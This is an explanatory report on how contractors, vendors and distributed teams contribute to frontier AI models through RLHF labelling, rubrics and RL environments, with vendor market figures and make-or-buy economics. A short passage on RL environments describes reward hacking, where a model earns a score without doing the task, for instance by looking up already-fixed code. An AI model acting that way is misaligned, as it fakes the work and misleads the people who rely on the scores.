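# Contractors and distributed teams in frontier AI development

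## Who works on a frontier AI model, and for whom?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called developers. Developers employ researchers and engineers, but they also depend on many outside people and organisations. Doctors and lawyers write and mark exercises for a model at an hourly rate, security specialists try to break it, and independent organisations measure what it can do. A contractor is paid to work on a task or for a period without being the developer's employee. Many contractors never deal with the developer because they sign with a vendor, a firm that supplies developers with people, data or testing.

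Mercor, a San Francisco vendor founded in 2023, lists a little over 400 employees on its website. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts the number of people Mercor pays by the hour at around 30,000, or about 75 contractors for every employee. Mercor has at least half a dozen competitors.

### From pretraining to release

Work on a new model begins with pretraining. A program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and code, and often images. At each step the model predicts the next piece of text, and the program slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the right piece more likely next time. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so developers have good reason to guard them closely. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Engineers periodically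 save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can restart after a fault or test the model's progress.

Employees do nearly all the work of pretraining. It takes an immense amount of computing but comparatively few people, and those people need access to the weights and to methods that competitors would want to learn. Outsiders contribute mostly through the training text, which they wrote for other people to read rather than to train a model.

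A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, the training that follows this first large run, shapes how the model behaves and involves thousands of contractors. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A labeller (a contractor who writes, compares or scores model answers) looks at two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The main model then answers new requests, and the reward model scores those answers in place of the labellers, using its approximation of their preferences. Training adjusts the main model to produce answers that score well.

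A weakness of RLHF explains much of today's market. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese translation of a magazine feature for which the reporter interviewed more than 30 workers, describes chatbots that had learned from ratings to sound clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Software was the exception, because a machine can check whether code runs, so a model can learn to program by trial and error. No comparable check exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers began spending billions of dollars on professionals who could spell out what good work in their field looks like. These professionals produce rubrics, which are written lists of weighted criteria that a person or another model uses to score an answer.

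A good deal of contract work now involves rubrics. Some contractors write them, some grade them, and some use them to mark a chatbot's answers. Others write the ideal answer, known in the trade as a golden output, or write out every step that led them to it, phrased as a chatbot's reasoning, so that the model has a pattern to follow. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for problems that the model still gets wrong, so the contractor must first come up with a request that it fails to answer correctly. One worker trying to do this with inventory dashboards told the reporter that it sounds easy but is really hard.

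The most elaborate product is the RL (reinforcement learning) environment, a simulated workplace or program in which a model attempts tasks and software scores the results. To build one, Mercor puts lawyers, consultants or bankers into teams, gives each team its own email, calendar and chat, and has it act out a business project and produce a hundred or more documents. One project involved an imaginary mining company that was considering a move into data centres. A second team then uses the minutes, slides and forecasts to write tasks that a model working inside the imaginary company fails. Workers can only guess how large the effort is, but one team's name included the words "management consulting" and the number 133.

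Testing happens alongside this work and increases as release approaches. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of exam questions or a simulated network to break into. Red-teaming is less structured, and involves deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can fix the faults. Employees do both kinds of testing, as do contractors, specialist firms such as Irregular, and outside evaluators, which are separate organisations that test the model or review the developer's claims about its safety. Sellers of training data have also moved into testing. According to Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile from an investment-research firm, Mercor publishes a benchmark of 200 cases from banking, law, consulting and medicine, and a model trained on Mercor's own data ranks first on the corporate law section. Such a ranking warrants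 caution because Mercor both sells training data and sets the test.

The developer's management decides whether to release a model, and employees do most of the work of deploying it, but contractors still work on it after release. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist who had lost most of her content marketing work to AI, spent part of her time at Mercor grading what seemed to be real conversations between a chatbot and its users. Many of the users appeared to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She scored how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right.

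### Inside or outside, near or far

Seven working arrangements cover nearly everyone who does this work. An employee may work in the developer's main office, or from another city or home. A developer may hire a contractor directly or through a vendor, which then normally provides the contract, pay and instructions. A crowd worker chooses small tasks from an open website, usually with little screening. An outside evaluator tests the model from its own offices with its own staff. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer, with access to some internal systems, on terms the two sides must negotiate.

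| | Near: in the same place as the developer's core team | Far: somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside: on the developer's payroll** | Employee in the main office | Employee in another office or at home |
| **Outside: not on the developer's payroll** | Direct contractor with a desk in the building; embedded evaluator | Direct contractor working remotely; contractor through a vendor; crowd worker; outside evaluator |

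The table shows where each arrangement usually falls. A vendor can send people to work in a client's office, and an outside evaluator may visit for a week.

Location and employer are separate axes because they affect the work differently. Co-location, which means working in the same place at the same time, makes it easy for people to ask a question or notice a mistake, regardless of who employs them. People outside the company have a different employer and usually a narrower view of what the work is for, even if they have a desk in the building.

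Katya's experience separates the two quite cleanly. Nobody told her whose model she was training. Managers spoke only of "the client", projects ran under code names, and contracts forbade any worker who worked out the client's identity to tell even a colleague. Distance had nothing to do with it. An employee of the developer who works from a cabin a thousand miles away would presumably know which company she works for and roughly why the task exists. Katya also had to install monitoring software on her computer, and that does have to do with distance, since no supervisor could see whether she was at her desk. (Vendors say they need the software to record hours correctly and to catch people who let a chatbot do the work.)

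### The vendor market

According to 科技迷M, Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the biggest vendors, hired thousands of people to write what a helpful assistant would say and to score its best replies, and these workers contributed much of ChatGPT's fluency. Many of those tasks required only careful reading and clear writing, but writing rubrics requires people who know the job. Surge now advertises Supreme Court litigators and former McKinsey project leaders. Vendors also recruit cooks, osteopaths, archivists, private detectives, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks, and one notice was for an expert in the humour of North Americans in their early to mid-teens.

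Such people are available partly because ordinary hiring is weak. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, found in August 2025 that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per posting had risen by 26%. Handshake has since started placing its job-seekers in AI training work.

Candidates usually meet an AI interviewer first. Mercor's interview lasts about 20 minutes, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports the company's claim that it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants. Mercor advertises more than five million experts, while Sacra describes a pool of 300,000 and more than 100,000 contractors hired to date. These figures are consistent if the five million are mostly people who once signed up, since 2% of five million is 100,000. Scale claims more than 700,000 graduates, while Sacra reports that it has about 300,000 contractors. The number of people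 who work through Mercor in a given week, 30,000, is a better measure than any of these totals.

Pay varies widely. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered copywriting from $45 an hour. Sacra puts the average for Mercor's experts above $85, and the $1,000 in Advisor Perspectives' headline is the top of the range. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, earns as much from 20 hours a week of AI training as from 40 hours with real families, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. Several teams share the work on her project. Kozak's team of 40 writes requests based on invented cases, such as a developmental history for a pupil who needs a special education plan, and attaches interview notes, school records and a medical report. Another team reviews the model's answers, and another adds more information. Kozak thinks hundreds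 of people work on the project, possibly more.

Mercor's finances are the best documented in the market because its financial documents leaked. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or some $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the largest customers. Gross revenue counts everything that customers pay, and about two-thirds of it goes to the contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

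These figures come from a private company that was seeking investors at the time, but a separate account agrees with them. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, reports that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, and that the company pays them more than $4 million a day. That is roughly $1.5 billion a year, against an annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to twelve months) of $2 billion in the early summer of 2026, a share slightly above the reported range but close enough for round numbers. For 30,000 people, $4 million a day averages a little over $900 per person a week, or about 11 hours of work at the average rate. This is only a rough estimate because the figures date from different months, but it suggests that the typical contractor works part-time. Some contractors nevertheless have no other income.

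Mercor has kept growing since then. Sacra estimates a gross run rate of $3 billion at the end of October 2026, which would already exceed the $2.8 billion that Mercor had forecast for the end of the year. This outside estimate deserves less weight than the leaked half-year figures. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reported that investors put in $750 million in November, at twice the valuation of a year earlier.

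Mercor's rivals are also big businesses, though their published figures measure different things. PYMNTS's *Surge AI Reportedly Targeting $1 Billion in First-Ever Fundraise*, citing Reuters, reports 2024 revenue of more than $1 billion for Surge and $870 million for Scale. Inc. Russia, summarising a TechCrunch report, says Handshake passed a gross run rate of $1 billion in 2026 and Micro1, a smaller vendor, went from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. Micro1 keeps $150 million to $200 million of that after paying its experts, about the same share as Mercor keeps.

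With so few customers, each one matters a lot. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026. Mercor told investors that it expects foundation-model companies to bring in less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as banks and other large firms start buying evaluation and training for their own AI systems. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs RL environments. Some researchers expect these environments to replace part of the human feedback that Mercor sells.

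Developers also depend on suppliers they share with competitors. According to PYMNTS, Scale lost customers and Surge benefited after Meta took a 49% stake in Scale in 2025 and hired away its chief executive. Some developers apparently did not want to send their training projects to a firm partly owned by a rival. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Micro1's founder says that his company does not sell to them. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients. A lawyer who writes rubrics for "the client" may therefore work for an American developer one month and its Chinese competitor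 the next, and her contract gives her no way to find out.

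## What makes a task suitable for someone outside the company?

Economists call the choice between doing a job in-house and paying an outsider to do it the make-or-buy decision. They had a theory of it long before language models existed, and computer scientists had a related one about dividing a large program among several teams. Together, the two theories give a developer five questions to ask about any task it might outsource.

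### When the details come later

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why companies exist if prices can direct people to wherever their work is worth most. He observed that a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, not because wages have changed. He answered that using the market costs something, because a buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for every job. An employer makes one contract, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits, then decides the details as they come up.

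Being able to decide the details of the work later is most useful to a buyer who does not yet know what she will want. Coase thought this mattered far more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state the main points in advance. Research is an extreme case, since one day's result may determine what is worth doing the next.

The right to give directions also separates an employee from a contractor, both in Coase's theory and in the English law of his day. A contractor promises a result and manages her own work. Coase admitted that nobody can draw a sharp line between the two, and AI training work is a borderline case. Katya, the former journalist who worked for Mercor, was a contractor, but hourly pay and monitoring software look a good deal like direction.

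Some work is also hard to write down because the people who do it cannot fully explain how. Polanyi (1962) began *Tacit Knowing* by observing that we know things we cannot tell. He knew how to ride a bicycle but could not explain how he kept his balance. He argued that we rely on many small details while paying attention to the whole they form, and that the details lose their meaning when we focus on them one by one. An engineer who glances at the curves of a training run and feels that something is off may be in this position. She could list what she looked at, but a stranger with the list might still miss the fault.

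A developer that does not yet know what it wants needs someone it can redirect, and that person can work remotely. If the task instead depends on tacit knowledge, location matters, because people usually pick up such knowledge by working side by side. A contractor in the office may learn it faster than an employee at home.

Coase expected the cost of organising work inside a firm, and the losses from mistakes, to rise as the work spread over more places. He therefore thought the telephone and the telegraph would help firms grow, because they made distant work cheaper to organise. In a note he added that the telephone also makes it cheaper to deal with outsiders, and that firms would shrink if this second effect were larger. Video calls likewise make it easier both to employ someone in another city and to hire a vendor there.

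### When the two sides come to depend on each other

Coase's theory explains why firms exist but is little help in predicting which jobs they will keep in-house. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) complained that people could explain anything after the fact by invoking some transaction cost. He proposed looking at how complex a transaction is, what disturbances may upset it, and above all what he called asset specificity. An asset is specific if it loses value when its owner puts it to another use or sells it to another customer.

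Skills can be specific in this sense. A cardiologist who writes rubrics about chest pain could do the same for any developer. An engineer who has spent two years with one developer's training code knows a great deal that is worth much less elsewhere, and the developer would struggle to replace her. Many people could have competed for her job at the start, but now she and the developer need each other. According to Williamson, every complex contract has gaps because nobody can foresee everything. If a costly surprise comes up that the contract doesn't cover, each side can hold out for better terms while work stops. Inside a firm, a manager with authority over both sides can settle the dispute.

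Williamson therefore expected firms to buy generic work and to bring specific work in-house when surprises could be expensive. Buying has the advantage that an independent supplier keeps what it saves, so it tries harder to save. Some arrangements, such as long-term contracts, fall between the two. Meta's stake in Scale is arguably another, and Scale's later loss of customers shows the risk to a supplier of tying itself closely to a single buyer. A buyer can also make a job less specific by redesigning it, usually with some loss of performance. A developer does something like this when it gives a vendor a standard format for rubrics instead of explaining its own methods.

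Williamson argued that no company could credibly promise to let a business it had bought run as before and step in only when something went wrong. This would apply even to a rich developer that bought its vendors. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself, the acquired staff have less reason to look after what they no longer own, and everyone spends more time on office politics. Coase made the simpler objection that different kinds of work are harder to organise together. A company that employed cooks, osteopaths and private detectives for a few weeks each would need managers who could tell good work from bad in all these trades.

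Researchers had tested the theory more than 800 times by 2006, and Williamson cites reviews that found the results broadly favourable. However, he is assessing his own theory, and all the tests predate the market for AI training data. One well-known study also points to another cause. Anderson and Schmittlein studied makers of electronic components, many of which used their own salespeople in some districts and independent agents in others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) reports that the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure what each person had sold. Of the factors that Williamson's theory emphasises, only confidential information had a significant effect, while specific training did not.

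### When only part of the work shows

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why measurement matters so much. In their model an employer pays a wage of αx + β, where x is a measured result, α is the commission on it, and β is a fixed sum. If a worker's tasks did not compete for her time, and the errors in measuring them were unrelated, the best commission on each would be

α = B′ / (1 + r C″ σ²)

Here B′ is what a little more effort is worth to the employer, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes a burden, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The worse the measurement, the lower the commission should be, because the worker's pay would otherwise depend mostly on luck.

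In real jobs, tasks usually compete for time. Suppose that a worker has two tasks, that an hour on either tires her equally, and that the employer can measure only one. Any commission above zero gives her a reason to spend every hour on the measured task. If the job is worthless without the other task, the employer then gets nothing of value for its money, so the best commission is zero, even if the worker does not mind risk. This conclusion assumes that people will willingly do some work for a fixed wage and divide it as the employer asks, which is true of some people and some jobs.

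Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also use the model to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A builder rushing to finish would skimp on care and good advice, which are hard to measure. Commercial construction is more standardised and buyers can check its quality, so bonuses for finishing on time are common.

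For a developer, the danger is clearest with rubrics. They are easy to count, but only another expert can judge whether one captures what a good lawyer would look for. Paying per rubric would probably produce many mediocre ones. Much of the work described so far pays by the hour instead, as the model would predict, although hours worked are also countable.

The model also applies to the choice between an employee and a contractor. Holmstrom and Milgrom define a contractor as someone who owns the assets she works with, so any gain in their value is hers. Without a strong commission, she will look after those assets and neglect the buyer's order. But a strong commission works badly when performance is hard to measure, so an employee on a fixed wage is then the better choice. Another remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The work on Mercor's imaginary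 companies happens to be divided this way. The realism of the first team's documents is a matter of judgement, but anyone can run the AI model to check that it fails the second team's tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also expect people who work from home to have more of their pay tied to results, presumably because an employer cannot keep them from other activities. Their only support for this is casual observation. If they are right, jobs whose results are hard to measure are poorly suited to remote workers, even those on the payroll.

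### Cutting the work into parts

The discussion so far has covered tasks in isolation, but a model is the product of many tasks that have to fit together. How well they fit depends partly on how the work was divided.

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) uses as its example a small program that reads lines of text, moves the first word of each line to the end until every word has stood first, and prints all the resulting lines in alphabetical order. Most programmers would make reading, shifting, sorting and printing separate modules. Parnas thought of a module as a responsibility assigned to someone, and by that standard this division is poor because every step uses the same table of stored lines. The teams have to design that table together before any of them can start, and a later change in how the program stores its text forces changes in every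 module.

Parnas proposed instead that each module hide one design decision from the others. Only one team knows how the program stores text, and the others call its module to get, say, the third letter of the second word. The teams need to agree only on the form of these calls, so they can start sooner and talk less. Parnas conceded that a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, and his evidence that the method worked came mostly from student projects. The reasoning nevertheless applies to contract work. When a developer asks a lawyer to "write a hard question about contract law and a rubric for it," each needs to know almost nothing about the other's work, including how the developer trains its model and how the lawyer thought of the question.

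*How Do Committees Invent*, a 1968 article by the programmer Melvin Conway, argues that when an organisation divides work badly, the flaws appear in the product. He reasoned that two parts of a system can connect only if the groups that designed them agreed on how, so the design ends up mirroring who talked to whom. This idea is now known as Conway's law. The article, reprinted in Softpanorama's *Conway law*, describes eight people who had to write two compilers, programs that translate code for a machine. Five worked on one and three on the other, and the compilers ended up running in five and three stages respectively.

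The number of pairs who might need to talk grows roughly as half the square of the number of people. The 40 writers on Tasha Kozak's special education team form 780 pairs, but almost none of them need to talk because each invented case is independent of the others. Many more pairs would need to talk if the 40 were engineers repairing one training run. Conway mocked the assumption that two people working for a year are equivalent to a hundred working for a week, though he thought it adequate for peeling potatoes. He advised organising a project according to its need for communication, but warned that this need changes whenever the design does.

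Conway's law is famous, but the evidence for it is limited. Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected his article because he had not proved his thesis. According to Softpanorama's page, distributed teams tended to build more modular products in research from Harvard Business School. That fits the law, but managers may also choose distributed teams for projects that are already modular.

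### Five questions for any task

A task is more suitable for someone outside the company if the developer can specify it in writing, which is the difficulty in both Coase's unfinished contracts and Polanyi's bicycle example. It also helps if someone can check the result cheaply, because of the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and if the task is separate from other work, a consideration that comes from Parnas and Conway. A task that needs secrets is less suitable, both because of specific knowledge and because confidential information was the factor that still mattered in the study of sales forces. Finally, given Williamson's concern with costly surprises, a task is more suitable if the developer can undo a mistake.

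| Question | What changes when the person is outside the company | What changes when the person is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer specify the task in writing? | The contract must describe the result, and a change of plan may mean a new contract | Instructions must replace showing and asking |
| Can someone check the result cheaply? | Without a check, paying for results rewards the wrong work | A supervisor cannot make up for a missing check by watching |
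| Does the task separate from other work? | Confidentiality terms may forbid useful conversations | Every conversation takes more effort |
| Does the task need secrets? | The person may work for a competitor next month | Secrets travel to equipment that the developer may not control |
| Can the developer undo a mistake? | The person may have less reason to report it | Colleagues may notice it later |

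How easily the work can be checked and whether it exposes secrets matter mainly when another company employs the worker. Whether the task can be separated from other work matters mainly when the worker is far away, although a vendor's code names and gag clauses can isolate people just as effectively. Clear written instructions matter in both cases. Whether the developer can undo a mistake matters equally for all workers, and it determines how much the other factors matter. Even a badly specified task is suitable to send out if the outcome is harmless, because the developer can throw the result away and try again.

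### An invented example

A little arithmetic shows how some of these answers combine. All the numbers here are invented. Let the cost of one piece of work be

cost = price + checking cost + q(1 − d)L

where q is the share of bad work, d is the chance that a check catches a bad piece, and L is the loss if it slips through. Suppose that an outsider charges $100 and gets 20% of the work wrong, while an employee costs $200 and gets 10% wrong. One task is to write a piece of code that comes with automatic tests. The other is to judge whether a training run is healthy, which takes another expert to check, and she catches only 30% of the errors.

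| Task | Done by | Price | Check | q | 1 − d | L | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with automatic tests | Outsider | $100 | $1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | $500 | $106 |
| Code with automatic tests | Employee | $200 | $1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | $500 | $203.50 |
| Judging a training run | Outsider | $100 | $80 | 0.2 | 0.7 | $5,000 | $880 |
| Judging a training run | Employee | $200 | $80 | 0.1 | 0.7 | $5,000 | $630 |

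The outsider is much cheaper for the code, but the employee is cheaper for the training run. Checking costs the same for both workers, so it cannot explain the difference. The employee costs $100 more per piece and makes one fewer mistake in every ten pieces, so she is worth hiring only if a mistake costs more than $1,000 on average after checking. That average, (1 − d)L, is $25 for the code and $3,500 for the training run.

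The employee is worth her salary here only if the tests are weak and a mistake does a lot of damage. If the code had no tests but a mistake still cost only $500, the outsider would remain cheaper. The outsider would also be cheaper if a mistake did $5,000 of damage but the tests still caught 95% of the faults, because the average loss per fault would be $250.

For the training run, d is the number to improve. If the check caught more than 80% of the errors, the outsider would be the cheaper choice, provided that the check cost the same for both workers. The outsider would also be cheaper, even with the weak check, if they got less than about 13% of the judgements wrong instead of 20%. A developer that invests in tests or in training its contractors can therefore sometimes change which tasks it can send out.

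The formula optimistically treats d as a fixed property of the check. People who are paid for passing a test learn what it misses, as teachers would in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, so the same check may catch less as more money depends on it. The formula also fits secrets badly, because a contractor can do flawless work and still leak something. The person making the decision may also care about a different loss from the company's. Conway describes a manager choosing a contractor for a crucial design. If he picks a bright newcomer that fails, people will blame him, but if he picks an established firm that fails, they will conclude that the problem was hard.

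The formula leaves out independence. A developer may want an outsider because she is not on its payroll, for example to test its safety claims. An employee could not replace her in that role, even if he did the same work more cheaply and accurately.

L also includes only the developer's losses. A badly judged safeguard may hurt people who are not parties to the contract, such as the model's users or strangers whose computers someone attacks with its help. Williamson recalls Coase's later argument, from 1960, that people who could bargain at no cost would settle such harms among themselves, whoever held the legal rights. Coase's point was that real bargaining always has a cost. The strangers do not know that the developer is considering an $80 check, so they cannot offer to pay for a better one.

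## How does contractors' work enter a model, and where can AI replace it?

Contractors' work affects a model's weights through the scores that the model's answers receive in post-training. Contractors almost never change the weights directly. Someone must first decide what deserves a high score. AI now does much of the scoring, but it has made less progress in making these decisions.

### Comparisons

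RLHF usually begins with the developer's employees, who write a guideline that tells labellers what to prefer, such as whether a short correct answer beats a longer one with a small mistake. The developer's model then produces two answers to the same request, which may come from a real user or be invented by a contractor. A vendor recruits labellers and gives them the guideline, and they choose between the answers. Their choices go back to the developer, whose employees use them to train the reward model and then train the main model. Labellers can work from anywhere because they need only the guideline and the text they are comparing.

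The reward model gives each answer a score, r. A standard formula turns two scores into a prediction of what a labeller will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Two equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1 more than B, the probability that the labeller chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

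Training adjusts the reward model to fit the labellers' choices as closely as possible. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 1. If they split evenly, the best gap is zero, and the pair does not train the main model to favour either answer. Agreement among labellers therefore matters a good deal, and it depends largely on how they are managed.

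A labeller doesn't record why she chose one answer over another, so the reward model may pick up the wrong reason. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists some familiar mistakes: reward models come to favour long answers or particular formatting, or pick up the labellers' biases. They also need a very large number of comparisons.

### Rubrics

A rubric states the reasons that a comparison leaves out. Suppose that a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit. A lawyer might write three criteria: the answer identifies the right law (weight 5), warns of the deadline for a claim (3) and uses plain language (2). The score is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the weight of all of them:

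score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. An answer that gives the right law in plain language but omits the deadline scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

The developer chooses the field and the kind of request, but contractors do much of the writing. On Katya's first project for Mercor, according to 科技迷M, several hundred contractors wrote requests, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the work. The developer runs the training itself, usually with a language model as the grader because people could not grade answers fast enough. Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each request, and each rubric held 7 to 20 criteria. If a grader checked every criterion separately, one pass through their 20,000 medical requests would require 2.2 million to 6.4 million judgments.

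Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared rubrics with the simpler method of asking a language model for a mark out of ten. They used each method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether an answer is concise, worked less well because it missed what each request needed.

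GPT-4o-mini judged answers both in training and on HealthBench, so the medical result may partly reflect Qwen learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This would not explain the improvement on a multiple-choice test.

Rubrics can also help where a correct answer exists, because a right-or-wrong check ignores how the model got there, and a lucky guess earns full marks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in a mathematical argument. It also cites work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics did better than using either alone.

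### RL environments

In an RL environment, the model does a job that can take many steps instead of giving a single answer. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes one example. A developer wants its model to make better slides, so it asks a vendor for a copy of PowerPoint in which the model can practise. The vendor builds the copy and hires consultants and designers to write a rubric for judging the slides. The developer then has the model make one slide deck after another in training and uses the rubric to tell the better attempts from the worse. Programming environments need less of this expert work. Vendors instead spend heavily on companies' existing code, including its old bugs and their fixes, and software can test whether the model's own fix works.

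Vendors can combine several copied programs into a simulated office. SemiAnalysis describes a coding task in which a request for a new feature arrives halfway through on Slack, the office chat program. Turing, another vendor, invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, which summarises a report in The Atlantic, says Cirrus Sleep's imaginary employees have salaries and personal lives, suffer from burnout and rarely take time off.

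Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and developers for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000, and one interviewee said a high-quality copy of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. One builder estimated that training on a task also uses about $2,400 of computing, so a bad task can waste more than its price.

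The usual training method compares a model's successful and failed attempts at the same task, so the task has to be hard enough that some attempts fail but easy enough that some succeed. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. One suggested that a developer might discard a task once the rate reached about 70%.

Their greatest concern was reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code where the bug is already fixed. Builders go through many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

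Some suppliers are very small. Inc. Russia reports that Halluminate, which has nine staff, sells simulated finance work to four of the five large American developers that keep their models' weights private. Its run rate exceeds $50 million a year, though both figures come from its chief executive. At Scale, almost half of new training-data projects involved RL environments by February 2026. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the investors in another environment builder. Some investors are therefore close to the suppliers' likely customers.

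### Who decides what counts as good?

The tenant's question shows why setting a rubric's weights matters more than applying them. Another answer that got both the law and the deadline right but was full of jargon would score 0.8, beating the plain-language answer's 0.7. If the lawyer had given plain language a weight of 3 and the deadline a weight of 2, the two scores would have been swapped, even with the same verdicts from the graders. A bad weight can distort the score of every answer to that request, while a grader's mistake affects only one. Similarly, a bad sentence in a guideline can mislead thousands of labellers.

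The same is true of scoring code. One researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a program's tests, although some are much better engineering than others. If the tests provide the whole score, whoever wrote them has decided that good engineering beyond that point counts for nothing, perhaps without noticing. (Anyone who wanted to tamper with a model would find the scoring code a tempting place to start.)

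Labellers do have some collective influence. If most of them prefer long answers, the reward model will learn to favour length regardless of the guideline.

| Route | Who mainly decides what counts as good | Who or what applies it | Who trains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Employees, through the guideline; labellers where it is vague | Labellers, then the reward model | Employees |
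| Rubrics | Contract professionals, for requests in fields that employees choose | Usually a language model | Employees |
| RL environments | Vendors' engineers and contract experts, or an in-house team | Software or a language model | Employees |

Individual contracts vary, and developers publish little about them. But rubrics have clearly moved some decisions from employees to outside professionals. Each professional decides only about her own requests, while employees still choose what to buy, what to throw away and how much each kind of task counts in the overall training.

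Some developers are also bringing environment building in-house. According to Barber and Denain, they want to avoid vendors' margins and keep their training priorities confidential, and their own staff are the experts on AI research tasks. Developers that still buy environments have a strong reason to share them, because an exclusive contract costs four or five times as much as a shared one, so one vendor's idea of good work can end up in several competing models. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that supply training data to Chinese developers.

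### What AI has taken over

AI feedback goes back to *Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, and a model picked whichever of two answers better fitted a principle. They trained the reward model on these choices instead of human judgements about harmful content. Human labellers still judged which answers were helpful. The principles served as labelling guidelines, so AI took over some of the work of applying a standard that people had written.

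AI graders are now routine, and a good rubric makes them more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues paired medical answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately worsened versions, then asked language models of various sizes to score both. Rubrics improved accuracy at every model size, and small models gained most. A developer can therefore pay an expert once to write the criteria and have a cheap model apply them thousands of times.

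Language models can also write rubrics, but the results are more mixed. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen with several kinds of score and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

| Source of the score during training | Result on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark for similarity to a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
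| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones when it had a good answer to work from. Without one, its rubrics lost most of their advantage over a plain comparison with the reference answer. Training the model to imitate experts' answers did worst, at 20.4%. At least for this small model, an expert's answer was more useful as the basis for a rubric than as a text to copy. The AI rubrics came from GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are old models, and newer ones may need less help.

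General labelling jobs have become less secure. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had dismissed about 500 general annotators while planning to hire many more specialists. WIRED reported the same month that more than 200 people who rated the output of Google's AI products through a vendor, GlobalLogic, had lost their contracts. Some feared that their ratings were being used to train an automatic replacement.

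Job cuts in this industry can have causes other than automation. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that Scale dismissed 14% of its workforce about a month after its 2025 deal with Meta and later cut dozens of jobs in its frontier data team. Scale, which had lost customers over the deal, attributed the later cuts to changing demand from clients. The workers dismissed were also Scale's own employees rather than its labellers.

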